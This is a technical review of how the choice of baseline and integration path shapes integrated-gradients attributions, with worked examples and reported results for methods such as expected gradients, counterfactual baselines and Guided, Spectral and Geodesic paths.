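More generally, the output is 0 at every baseline of the form (b, 0), and the attributions are 3(2 − b)/2 and 3(2 + b)/2. With b = −4 they are 9 and −3. By varying b we can get any split that adds up to 6, so in this example requiring a zero score doesn't rule out any split. The split depends entirely on what we count as an absence of signal.

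Sundararajan and colleagues accept that an image of random noise, like a black image, signifies the absence of objects, but say that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the all-zero input by analogy with speed. When we give a car's speed without a reference point, we mean relative to the ground, and they think we describe the content of an image relative to black in the same way. But they show that black is not neutral for every model. DETR, a network that finds objects and draws boxes around them, still produces boxes and class scores for a completely black image. Cui and Fan respond by defining the baseline by its input and accepting whatever the model outputs for it. This gives up the neutral prediction that Sundararajan and colleagues used to justify the black image.

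The meaning of a zero input also depends on how the data were prepared. Climate scientists often train networks on standardised departures from the long-term average. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that a zero input then represents the average climate rather than an absence of information.

### Why this output rather than that one?

The second view comes from research on how people explain things to each other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a survey of this research by Miller, who found that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen. Their explanations answer the question "Why P rather than Q?", even when nobody mentions Q. *The Explanation Game* (2019) applies this to Shapley-value attributions. Existing methods disagree because each compares the input with something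 different, so whoever wants the explanation should choose the comparison deliberately. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe the baseline as the answer to "Compared to what?"

*Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) argues that attribution is ill-defined without a baseline, even for very simple models. For example, the linear model F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ outputs 12 at the input (2, 3). With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 6 and 6. If the baseline is instead the average input, say (4, 1), where the output is 14, the attributions are −6 and 4. The first feature raised the output compared with zero and lowered it compared with the average. Which comparison is useful depends on what the user wants to know.

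On this view, the black image is a legitimate baseline for the question "why this score rather than the score of a dark picture?", but it has no special status. This seems the better account, since it explains why people who think the baseline should represent "no information" keep proposing different inputs. However, it has two weaknesses.

One problem with this view is that a question in words rarely picks out a single input. For the question "Why diabetes rather than no diabetes?", many different people without diabetes could be the baseline. The other problem is that people can choose a comparison to hide something. A bank could compare each loan applicant with someone from the same postcode, and the postcode would then get an attribution of zero however much the model relied on it. Letting the applicant choose the comparison helps only if the applicant knows enough to choose well.

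### The blind spot

The postcode trick works because a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee trace the problem to missingness, or what it means for a feature to be absent. This is clear in game theory, where a player is either in a coalition or not. Most machine-learning models cannot take an input with a missing feature, so we have to fill in a number, and that number may have a meaning of its own.

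They give the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Suppose a patient has a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal, and we explain the model's high risk estimate with an all-zero baseline. Blood sugar then gets an attribution of 0, and any difference in risk goes to the other features. In images, a black baseline gives black pixels an attribution of 0, so the attributions for a photograph of a killer whale missed the black parts of the animal. Any other constant colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour.

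The formula correctly gives zero attribution to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, since that feature cannot account for a difference between their outputs and a missing feature should get no credit. The mistake is to read the zero as "the model does not use this feature". Values close to the baseline cause a milder version of the problem. In the product example, the attribution of x₁ shrinks steadily from 3 to 0 as its baseline value moves from 0 to 2.

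### Baselines for images

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives to a constant colour. Each avoids some problem of the others and has one of its own.

- **Maximum distance.** This baseline replaces every pixel with the permitted value furthest from it. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.2 becomes 1 and a pixel of 0.9 becomes 0. No pixel can equal its baseline value, so there is no blind spot. But the baseline depends heavily on the image and even shows the outlines of objects, so it hardly represents missing information.
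- **Blur.** A blurred copy represents missing detail, which matches how people think of an unclear picture. However, blurring barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. The attributions therefore favour edges and fine texture, and the inside of an evenly coloured object may get little even if the network relies on its colour.
- **Uniform noise.** Here every pixel gets a random value from the permitted range, so no colour is special. By chance, some of these values fall close to those of the input, and the pixels concerned get almost nothing. The result is a speckled map that changes with each random draw.
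- **Gaussian noise.** This baseline is the input itself plus random noise of standard deviation σ, kept within the permitted range. If σ is very small, the outputs at the baseline and the input are nearly equal, and by completeness there is almost nothing to divide up. If σ is very large, the baseline approaches uniform noise. The user has to pick something in between.

Averaging the attributions over many random draws removes the speckles. It assumes that pixels vary independently, although neighbouring pixels in real photographs are usually similar.

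### Uninformative for the model

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, distinguishes inputs that are uninformative to people, with respect to the data, and to the model. A black image tells people nothing, but it is highly informative to a network trained to tell black images from white ones. Tan therefore proposes the input at which the model is least certain:

x′ = argmaxₓ H(p(x)), where H(p) = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

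Here p(x) is the list of the model's class probabilities for x, and H is its entropy, which is greatest when all classes are equally likely. Gradient ascent finds such an input once, and that input then serves as the baseline for all the model's predictions.

Tan tried this on small artificial data sets in which only certain features determined the label. The constant baselines whose attributions came closest to the known answer lay near the entropy peak. Handwritten digits have no known answer, so Tan compared their attributions with a consensus of several explanation methods. The best baselines again tended to lie near the peak, but less closely. This result is weaker evidence because the methods behind the consensus may share faults.

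Another problem, as with the zero score, is that many inputs can have equal class probabilities. With two classes, these inputs make up the whole decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to the other. Gradient ascent picks one of them for reasons unrelated to the user's question, and the result could be as odd as the doctored microscope.

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) specify only the prediction at the baseline. Their method starts at the input and moves step by step towards a point where all classes are equally likely. The attributions sum to the difference in output between the input and the point it reaches, so that point acts as the baseline. They mention that the target could instead be a prediction that favours a particular other class, or a tie between two classes. The same procedure can therefore compare the input with "no information" or address a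 question such as "why a wolf rather than a husky?"

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also note that baselines that are all neutral for the network can give very different attributions. They recommend choosing the point on the decision boundary that is closest to the input and lies within the range of the training data. The path then crosses the boundary only once, and they expect the attributions to be positive. They tested this rule on synthetic data, including simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels were informative.

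Attributions that are always positive are a doubtful advantage. For example, suppose a linear classifier has the score F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the decision boundary F = 0. The closest boundary point lies in the direction of the coefficients, so using it as the baseline makes each feature's share proportional to its squared coefficient. At the input (4, −3), where the score is 6, the attributions are 4.15 and 1.85. With a zero baseline they would be 12 and −6, which shows that the negative value of x₂ lowered the score. The closest-point attributions don't show this, and because their ratio is 9 to 4 for every input, they describe the model's coefficients more than the individual case.

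### Expected gradients

Another option is to use many real examples as baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients for this purpose. If p(x′) is the probability density of the training data, the attribution of feature i is

EGᵢ(x) = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) p(x′) dx′

Computed directly, this would be expensive, since 200 baselines with 50 steps each would take 10,000 gradients. But the integral inside IGᵢ is itself an average, taken over values of α spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can therefore merge the two averages into one:

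EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

where E is the average over random training examples x′ and random values of α. To estimate it, we draw k pairs of a training example and a value of α, compute one gradient for each, and average:

EGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σⱼ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) × ∂F(x′⁽ʲ⁾ + α⁽ʲ⁾(x − x′⁽ʲ⁾))/∂xᵢ

Erion and colleagues needed this reduction in computation because they computed attributions during training, to steer networks towards attributions with certain properties, such as smoothness across neighbouring pixels. One draw per example was enough because the errors averaged out over many training steps. Explaining a single prediction takes more draws. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 and found that expected gradients converged more slowly than integrated gradients with the same number of samples.

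Averaging the completeness equation over the baselines gives

EG₁ + … + EGₙ = F(x) − E[F(x′)]

The last term is the mean of the outputs at the baselines, which generally differs from the output at the mean baseline. In the product example, suppose the input is (2, 3) and the two baselines are (0, 0) and (2, 2). The outputs at the baselines are 0 and 4, so their mean is 2, but the output at the mean baseline (1, 1) is 1.

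| Baseline | Output there | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (3, 3) | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Average of the two rows above | 2 | (1.5, 2.5) | 4 |
| The mean baseline (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 3) | 5 |

Expected gradients gives the third row and integrated gradients from the mean baseline gives the fourth.

The corresponding question is "why this output rather than the model's average output on the training data?" This works well for the blood-sugar example. Hardly any patient in the data has a blood sugar of 0, so a patient who does would differ from nearly all the baselines, and blood sugar could get a large attribution.

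Erion and colleagues say their method eliminates the choice of a baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether it only postpones the problem, since the user now has to choose a distribution. Their doubt is justified, because training data from a specialist clinic and from a general health survey would give different averages and so different attributions for the same patient and model. A user may also prefer to compare the patient only with healthy people, or only with people of the same age.

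### What averaging hides

Attributions from different baselines can cancel when averaged. Take the linear model F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (2, 3), with baselines (0, 3) and (4, 3). The attributions are (6, 0) and (−6, 0), so expected gradients gives (0, 0). Completeness holds because the output at the input is 12, which is also the average of the baseline outputs, 6 and 18. Someone who saw only the averaged attributions would not learn that x₁ made a large difference in both comparisons.

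For any linear model, expected gradients equals the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. So the blind spot has moved to the mean, where a feature gets zero attribution. This need not happen in nonlinear models. If risk is high for both low and high blood sugar, an average blood sugar value will usually get a negative attribution, because the risk is lower there than at most of the baselines.

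*The Explanation Game* computes the attributions for each sampled baseline separately before summarising them. It does this for Shapley values, but the same method works with integrated gradients. The user can then see whether the attributions agree or form groups that correspond to different comparisons. This takes more computation than the merged formula because each baseline needs its own integral.

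### A healthy version of the same patient

A baseline averaged over other people also compares the patient with different anatomy. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, instead use an artificial image of how the same patient might look without the disease. They developed this for medical images in which the disease can be an absence. In manometry, for example, a catheter measures pressure in the gullet during swallowing, and software displays the readings as an image. Some disorders show up as missing pressure, so the diseased region is dark. A black baseline matches that region, so the region gets almost no attribution.

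Geiger and colleagues say that a baseline has basic missingness if the model's score for the disease is near neutral there. Their stricter requirement, semantic missingness, has three conditions:

1. The score for the disease is near neutral.
2. The baseline is a plausible medical image, meaning that it lies among the kind of images in the data.
3. It is close to the patient's own image.

They call an input that meets all three a counterfactual. Under the second view, it is the baseline for the question "why diseased rather than healthy, for this particular patient?"

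They then define a perfect counterfactual baseline x*, which has a neutral score and differs from the input x only in a minimal set S of features, where the difference in score depends only on the features in S. Their first proposition is that, with this baseline, integrated gradients gives zero to every feature outside S, and the attributions inside S sum to F(x) − F(x*). Features outside S have the same value in both images, so they fall in the blind spot and get zero. By completeness, the attributions inside S must then sum to the whole difference in score.

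The proposition is correct, but it would hold for any baseline that matches the input outside some set of features S, whether or not S has anything to do with disease. Geiger and colleagues describe S both as the diseased part of the image and as the features responsible for the prediction. These are the same only if the model relies on the disease alone. If the model also responds to a label in the corner of the X-ray, and the baseline keeps that label, the label gets zero attribution. The only sign of this would be a disease score that stays high at the baseline, so users should check that score.

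The second proposition covers imperfect counterfactuals. Let b be any baseline and d its distance from x*. Then

‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; x*)‖ ≤ K × d, where K = (L/2) × ‖x − x*‖ + G

The left side is the distance between the two lists of attributions. G bounds the size of the slopes, and L bounds how fast the gradient changes. To prove the inequality, Geiger and colleagues compare the straight lines from b and from x* to the input. At stage α, the two points are (1 − α)d apart, so their gradients differ by at most L(1 − α)d. Averaged over α, the difference is at most Ld/2, which gives the first term of K. The second term accounts for the change in the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

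A closer baseline therefore has a smaller upper bound on its error, but its actual error can be larger than that of a more distant baseline. In the product example, if the perfect counterfactual is (0, 0), its attributions are (3, 3). The baseline (1, 0) is at a distance of 1 from it and gives (1.5, 4.5), an error of 2.12. The baseline (1, 1.5) is further away, at 1.80, but gives (2.25, 2.25), an error of 1.06.

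Geiger and colleagues also tested the idea on brain scans of healthy people. They added a tumour-shaped object to a random half of the scans and trained a classifier to detect it. The original version of each altered scan was therefore an exact counterfactual. As they moved the baseline from the exact counterfactual through generated ones to a black image, the attributions matched the added object less and less closely.

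### Results on real patients

Nobody has the exact counterfactual for a real patient, so a generative model has to approximate it. Geiger and colleagues tried two kinds of model. The first, a variational autoencoder, compresses the image into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. They adjusted the code until the classifier was 99% confident that the reconstructed image was healthy. The second, a diffusion model, adds noise to the image and then removes it, steered towards healthy images. It does not use the classifier, which rules out the worry that the classifier shapes its own explanation.

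The evaluation used 80 manometry images, 263 chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, and 277 brain scans with tumours. Experts had marked the diseased region in each image. The table gives the percentage of total attribution outside that region, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| White | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| Blurred | 89 | 87 | 81 |
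| Uniform noise | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| 50 training images (expected gradients) | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| 50 healthy training images (expected gradients) | 82 | 92 | 74 |
| Counterfactual from the autoencoder | 72 | 88 | 61 |
| Counterfactual from the diffusion model | 75 | 85 | 60 |

The best counterfactual baseline beat the best standard one on all three data sets, and the differences were statistically significant. The gain was 11 percentage points for manometry, but only 5 for the brain scans and 2 for the chest X-rays. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals of the same patient changed these figures by at most 2 points. Comparing patients with other, healthy people helped much less, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy the same.

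Even with the best baseline, most of the attribution fell outside the marked region. The attributions could be wrong, or the classifiers could be using other parts of the image, as with the boxes drawn around objects in photographs. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that their pixel-replacement tests could not distinguish between these explanations. The figures are good evidence that counterfactual baselines give medically more plausible maps, but weaker evidence that the maps describe the classifier more accurately.

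### Dependence on the generative model

The generated images were far from perfect. Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal features to measure how far groups of images were from real healthy ones, with lower numbers meaning greater similarity.

| Images compared with real healthy ones | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real healthy images | 52 | 21 | 16 |
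| Real diseased images | 1,038 | 414 | 1,240 |
| Counterfactuals from the autoencoder | 443 | 388 | 291 |
| Counterfactuals from the diffusion model | 599 | 348 | 814 |

On the chest X-rays, the counterfactuals were almost as far from healthy images as the diseased images were, which fits the small gain there. But a more realistic group of counterfactuals did not always give better attributions. On the brain scans, the autoencoder's images were much closer to healthy ones than the diffusion model's, yet both gave about equally good attributions. When Geiger and colleagues added noise to the counterfactuals, the attributions got worse on all three data sets.

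Both generators also altered healthy parts of the image. The average change per pixel was 1.7 to 5.4 times as large inside the marked region as outside it, but the area outside is usually much larger. When Geiger and colleagues used the plain difference between the input and the counterfactual as the explanation, 87% to 97% of that difference fell outside the marked region. Integrated gradients did better because it gives little weight to changes that barely affect the classifier's score.

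A generator also learns what "healthy" looks like from its training data, including any correlations in that data. If most of the diseased patients' X-rays carry a certain visible label, a generator steered towards healthy images may remove the label along with the disease. The label can then receive some of the attribution if the classifier responds to it. If a different generator left the label in place, the label would receive zero attribution for the same patient and classifier.

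## The view that the path should follow the model or the data

Some researchers keep a simple baseline, often the black image, and change the path from it to the input, because they blame the straight line for much of the speckle in attribution maps. Their paths depend on the model's gradients or on what real data look like. Most of these methods satisfy completeness and beat the straight line on some tests. But a path that depends on the model generally breaks linearity, and the test scores are fairly weak evidence that the new attributions describe the model better.

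### What goes wrong on the straight line

One complaint is that the line crosses off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as half-faded photographs. In genetics, for example, people carry zero, one or two copies of a variant, so a point halfway between two genomes can contain half a copy. Rounding each number helps only a little. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) points out that nobody in the data has the resulting combination of values.

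The other complaint is that a path can cross steep regions where large positive and negative contributions from different features cancel at each point, so individual attributions can grow a lot while the output hardly changes. *Guided Integrated Gradients*, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, shows this for one photograph. After about 30% of the straight line, the output was nearly constant but the gradient was still large. Each pixel's contributions often did not cancel along the line either, because gradients at different points tended to point in similar directions.

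In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) trained a small network on two features to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. The network's output was almost flat except at the boundary between the clouds, so they expected similar attributions for all points well inside the same crescent. But when the line from the baseline ran mostly through the steep region, integrated gradients gave one coordinate a large positive attribution and the other a large negative one.

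Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, call a related effect a shadow. They moved a bump in a function around a circle, keeping it far from the input. The input's attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input.

In both examples, integrated gradients correctly adds up the function's changes along the line. Critics object that the function's behavior there has little to do with the input. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the attributions are for.

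### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues would ideally choose the path with the smallest total of absolute contributions, summed over all features. Finding it would require knowing the model's slopes everywhere, so they take a greedy approach:

1. Start at the baseline.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Among the features that have not yet reached their input values, pick those with the smallest absolute slopes. For images, this means 10% of the pixels.
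4. Move only these features towards their input values.
5. Add each moved feature's slope times the distance it moved to its attribution.
6. Repeat from step 2 until every feature has its input value.

For the function F = x₁ + 6x₁x₂(1 − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), x₂ affects the output only when it is strictly between 0 and 1.

- On the straight line (α, α), the slope for x₁ is 1 + 6α(1 − α), which averages 2. The slope for x₂ is 6α(1 − 2α), which averages −1. The attributions are (2, −1).
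- Guided Integrated Gradients starts with slopes of 1 and 0, so x₂ moves first. Its slope stays at 0 as long as x₁ is 0, so it reaches 1 with an attribution of 0. Then x₁ moves from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1. The attributions are (1, 0).

If x₂ can only be 0 or 1 in real data, the second answer is clearly better. It is also the Shapley value.

The method does less well on the running example F = x₁ × x₂. At the baseline (0, 0) both slopes are 0, so both features start to move towards (2, 3). x₂ then has the smaller slope, because its slope is the value of x₁, which has moved less. So x₂ reaches 3 first, and with small enough steps the attributions approach (6, 0). For the input (3, 2) they approach (0, 6). When the two input values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the input can therefore shift the whole attribution from one feature to the other, whereas the straight line always splits it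 equally.

Moving some pixels before others also produces images in which part of the photograph has its original pixel values and part is still black. These could be further from the training data than a uniformly darkened photograph. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues divide the straight line into segments and run the algorithm on each, which forces the path back to the line at points they call anchors.

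They tested how well the attributions separated pixels that people had marked as relevant from the rest. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. All methods that needed a baseline used a black one.

| Method | ImageNet photographs | Open Images photographs | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
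| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

The ImageNet figures are for one of three networks, and the other two gave similar gains. On the 165 retinal scans, the version without anchors did worse than an edge detector, which does not use the network. The version with 20 anchors did better than the straight-line path. The edge detector also beat integrated gradients on Open Images, so a method can score well here without using much information about the network.

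### From coarse to fine

Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step. This changes both the baseline and the path. A pixel can change brightness along the path even if it has the same value at both ends, so it can receive an attribution that it would never get on the straight line. In the tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, the method scored 0.662 on the ImageNet photographs, 0.619 on Open Images and 0.830 on the retinal scans.

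Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, keep the black baseline and introduce large structures before fine detail. They treat the difference between the input and the baseline as a matrix, one per colour channel. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

x − x′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

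Each uₖvₖᵀ is a pattern built from one column and one row, and σₖ is its strength. The path is

γ(α) = x′ + Σₖ φₖ(α) σₖuₖvₖᵀ

where φₖ rises from 0 to 1 and starts rising earlier for stronger patterns. A setting called the overlap controls how much the patterns' rises coincide. An overlap of 1 gives the straight line, and Kim and colleagues use 0.4.

The first few patterns give the best approximation to the difference, in squared error, that so few patterns can give. Kim and colleagues are careful to say that this justifies how they build the path, not the faithfulness of the attributions. The intermediate images can also be odd. Suppose the image has four pixels, three at full brightness 1 and a black one in the bottom right corner. The strongest pattern alone is

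| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Bottom | 0.72 | 0.45 |

If the patterns are added one after the other, the black pixel brightens to 0.45 and then goes dark again, and the pixel diagonally opposite exceeds full brightness.

Kim and colleagues scored each method by how fast the model's confidence rises as the highest-ranked pixels are added, minus the corresponding score for when they are removed. With a ResNet18 network on ImageNet, the straight-line path scored 0.159, Guided 0.251, Blur 0.312 and Spectral 0.342. Spectral came first in seven of nine combinations of data set and network. It took 1.21 seconds per image, compared with 1.05 for the straight-line path. In a small test on text, Spectral came close to integrated gradients only with a large overlap, which makes sense because the order of the patterns has no obvious meaning in text.

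### Paths that follow or avoid the model's slopes

In several methods, the gradient determines the direction of the path. Martino and Tschiatschek describe Adversarial Gradient Integration, which follows the steepest ascent through input space, and IG², which constructs a baseline and a path together by matching the network's internal representation of another example. The results of these methods vary a lot. In tests by Kim and colleagues with one network on pet photographs, IG² scored 0.606 and the straight line scored 0.526. With another network on flowers, IG² scored 0.019, Adversarial Gradient Integration scored 0.014, and the straight line scored 0.177.

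Geodesic Integrated Gradients, by Salek and Enguehard, instead looks for the path of least resistance. A geodesic is a shortest path, and they measure length by how much the model's output changes on the way:

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |dF(γ(t))/dt| dt

For problems with few features, the method samples many points, links each to its nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight that grows with its length and the size of the gradients along it. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route from baseline to input with the lowest total weight. For images, the method starts with the straight line and bends it by numerical optimisation, balancing the need to stay close to the line against the need to avoid large gradients.

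On 100 photographs, covering the pixels with the largest attributions reduced the model's confidence more when the attributions came from this method than when they came from the straight line, with summary scores of 0.27 and 0.21. The method took about 840 seconds per image instead of one, and Salek and Enguehard lacked the computing time to tune its settings. They also had to add a penalty because the optimisation tended to pull the ends of the path away from the baseline and the input, and completeness holds only between the path's actual endpoints.

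A more serious problem with the theory is that many paths can be equally short. If the output never falls along a path, L equals the total rise, which is the smallest possible length. For x₁ × x₂ from (0, 0) to (2, 3), every monotone path is therefore a shortest path, although these paths can divide the output of 6 between the two inputs in any proportion. Salek and Enguehard recognise that shortest paths are not unique where the model is flat, but this example shows that they can also fail to be unique where it is not flat. In practice, the attributions depend on how the software searches for a path.

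They also propose a new axiom, no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to sum to the absolute change in output. They state a theorem that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is a geodesic. The linear model F = x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. From (0, 0) to (2, 1), every path gives attributions of 2 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 3, but the output changes by 1. No path can satisfy the axiom here, and it is hard to see why one should, since the two features change the output in opposite directions.

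### Paths near the data

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a geodesic through a variational autoencoder's latent space as its path, so every point on the path decodes to a fairly realistic image. The researchers also train the classifier on the reconstructed images. Salek and Enguehard consider this a practical drawback because the method does not explain a classifier trained on the original images. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, Manifold Integrated Gradients scored lower than the straight-line path in seven of nine cases, and the two never differed by more than 0.025.

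The genotype method routes the path through people in the data set instead of using a learned model, so each step lands on a real combination of values. Other paths follow a causal graph so that causes change before their effects. Even a path made of real examples does not determine how to share credit among correlated features.

Diffusion models provide another kind of path, from noise to a finished image. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) examines two methods that use such paths, DDPath and DiffIG, and finds flaws in both. DDPath's published algorithm averages the gradients without multiplying them by the distance moved. For F = x it always returns 1, even when x goes from 0 to 1/2, so it is not complete. DiffIG steers its paths with a predictor trained on nearly the same score that its creators use to evaluate it. Their own results show that DiffIG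 keeps 96% to 99% of the best score with the steering turned off, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from averaging over many paths.

Murphy and Shrestha replace the path of single inputs with a path of probability distributions. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with random noise for every pixel and gradually narrows the distribution around the actual image. It then divides up the change in the model's average output. This weakens the shadows because the early averages cover a wide area. But the final distribution still contains some noise, so the attributions sum to a change in average output rather than in the output for the actual image. With 10 random samples per step, an image took 1.1 seconds instead of 0.165.

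### Changing the weights

Another group of methods keeps the straight line and changes how much each point on it counts. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average integrated gradients over baselines drawn at random from the line itself. They prove that this equals a single integral in which the slope at α has a weight G(α), the probability that the random baseline lies before α. If the baselines are spread evenly, G(α) = α:

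PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the product example, this gives attributions of (2, 2), which sum to 4 instead of 6. The missing 2 is the average output along the line, so the attributions sum to the output at the input minus that average.

Kamalov and colleagues show that if the slopes contain random noise, their method cuts the variance of an attribution to a third. But the method also shrinks the attributions themselves, by half when the slope is constant. Dividing ordinary attributions by 2 would cut their variance to a quarter, so relative to the size of the attribution, the noise in their method is about 15% larger than in ordinary attributions.

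The weights also favour the end of the line, where many networks have already saturated. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, with baseline 0 and input 2, the attribution drops from 1 to 1/4. Integrated Decision Gradients instead emphasises the part of the line where the output changes fastest. In Murphy and Shrestha's tests with ResNet-50, 61% of its positive attribution fell on the object, compared with 52% for the standard method.

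Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, change how each step's credit is divided among the features. They take the small change in output at each step and give feature i the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i. A small τ concentrates the credit on the steepest features, and a large τ spreads it almost equally. They recommend τ = 3. The shares add up to 1, so the method is complete.

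Across eleven networks, Myana and colleagues report attributions that match the marked objects about 24% better than those of the next-best method and are about 47 times as stable when the input changes slightly. In tests of whether the highest-ranked pixels affect the prediction, the method did about as well as its best rivals. The stability result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a map that gave every pixel an equal share would also hardly vary with the input. Myana and colleagues warn that less noise and more stability do not guarantee faithfulness.

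No share is exactly zero, so the dummy axiom fails. For example, if F = x₁, the model ignores the second feature. With baseline (0, 0), input (1, 1) and τ = 3, the shares are 0.58 and 0.42, so the ignored feature gets 42% of the output.

### Why linearity fails

Suppose first that the path γ depends only on the baseline and the input. The slope of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their slopes, and integration preserves sums. So for any models F and G and numbers a and b,

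Aᵢ(aF + bG; γ) = a × Aᵢ(F; γ) + b × Aᵢ(G; γ)

If the path depends on the model, each term in the linearity equation has its own path. The left side uses the path for aF + bG, while the right side uses the paths for F and for G. These paths can run through different regions, so the two sides need not be equal.

With Guided Integrated Gradients, adding a term that contains only x₂ to a model can lower the attribution of x₁. For example, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the attributions are (6, 0) for F = x₁x₂ and (0, 3) for G = x₂, which add up to (6, 3). In the combined model x₁x₂ + x₂, the slopes at the baseline are 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ moves first and reaches 2 without changing the output. Then x₂ moves from 0 to 3 with a slope of 3 and receives an attribution of 9. The attributions for the combined model are therefore (0, 9) instead of (6, 3).

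With a fixed path, attributions combine in the same way as the scores they explain. The attributions for "wolf rather than husky" are the wolf attributions minus the husky attributions, and the attributions for the average of two networks are the average of the networks' attributions. Guided Integrated Gradients guarantees neither. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that it satisfies several other axioms but leave additivity for further study.

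Paths that depend on the image or the data but not on the explained model preserve linearity. Blur and Spectral Integrated Gradients therefore satisfy this axiom, unlike Guided Integrated Gradients, whose path depends on the model. The table shows which axioms still hold.

| Method | What it changes | Completeness | Dummy axiom | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | Path | Yes | Yes | No |
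| Blur | Path and baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spectral | Path | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geodesic | Path | Between its actual endpoints | Yes | No |
| Reveal-IG, fixed final noise | Inputs become distributions | For the average output | Yes | Yes |
| Path-sampled | Weights along the line | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy-regularized | Weights of the features | Yes | No | No |

Guided Integrated Gradients also satisfies implementation invariance. It satisfies symmetry too, because interchangeable features with equal values have equal slopes and move together. However, it violates affine scale invariance. In the rescaled product example, 6u₁u₂ with input (1, 1), the slopes stay equal, so the path is straight and the attributions are (3, 3) instead of (6, 0). This violation matters more for features with different units, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, than for pixels, which share a scale.

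None of this contradicts Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorems that single out the straight line, because those theorems do not cover paths that depend on the model. They also do not show that a path should ignore the model. Someone who cares more about avoiding steep regions than about adding up attributions can reasonably give up linearity.

### The case for keeping the straight line

Kavak and Wachinger point out that changing the path between fixed endpoints only moves credit between features, and only where features interact. In an additive model, F = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), the slope for each feature depends on that feature alone, so every path gives feature i the same credit, gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ). A curved path therefore cannot remove noise without moving the same amount of credit elsewhere.

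Many of the new methods also change the baseline, so it is unclear whether their gains come from the path or the baseline. To separate the two effects, Kavak and Wachinger used image generators to produce curved paths from noise to photographs, then straightened each path while keeping its endpoints. With a diffusion model, the straight version was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With a second type of generator, which produces straighter paths, it was better in 10 and worse in 13. So the curves did not help consistently, though the second result does not favour the straight line. They did not test geodesic paths through an autoencoder.

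An adaptive path also adds choices. For Guided Integrated Gradients, researchers must set the number of anchors, which determined whether the method beat the straight line on the retinal scans. They must also choose an overlap for Spectral Integrated Gradients, τ for the entropy-regularized method, and a generative model for paths near the data. If they make these choices based on test scores, the attributions partly reflect the test.

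Cleaner maps are also a poor guide to whether a method explains the network's choice of class. Kavak and Wachinger included two older methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, which produce almost the same map for every class. The similarity between maps for the correct class and a random other class was 0.9999 for Deconvolution and 0.98 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 means identical. Such maps cannot be used to explain why the network chose one class over another. Yet their brightest pixel fell on the object in 78% and 84% of cases, respectively, because the maps trace the object's outlines.

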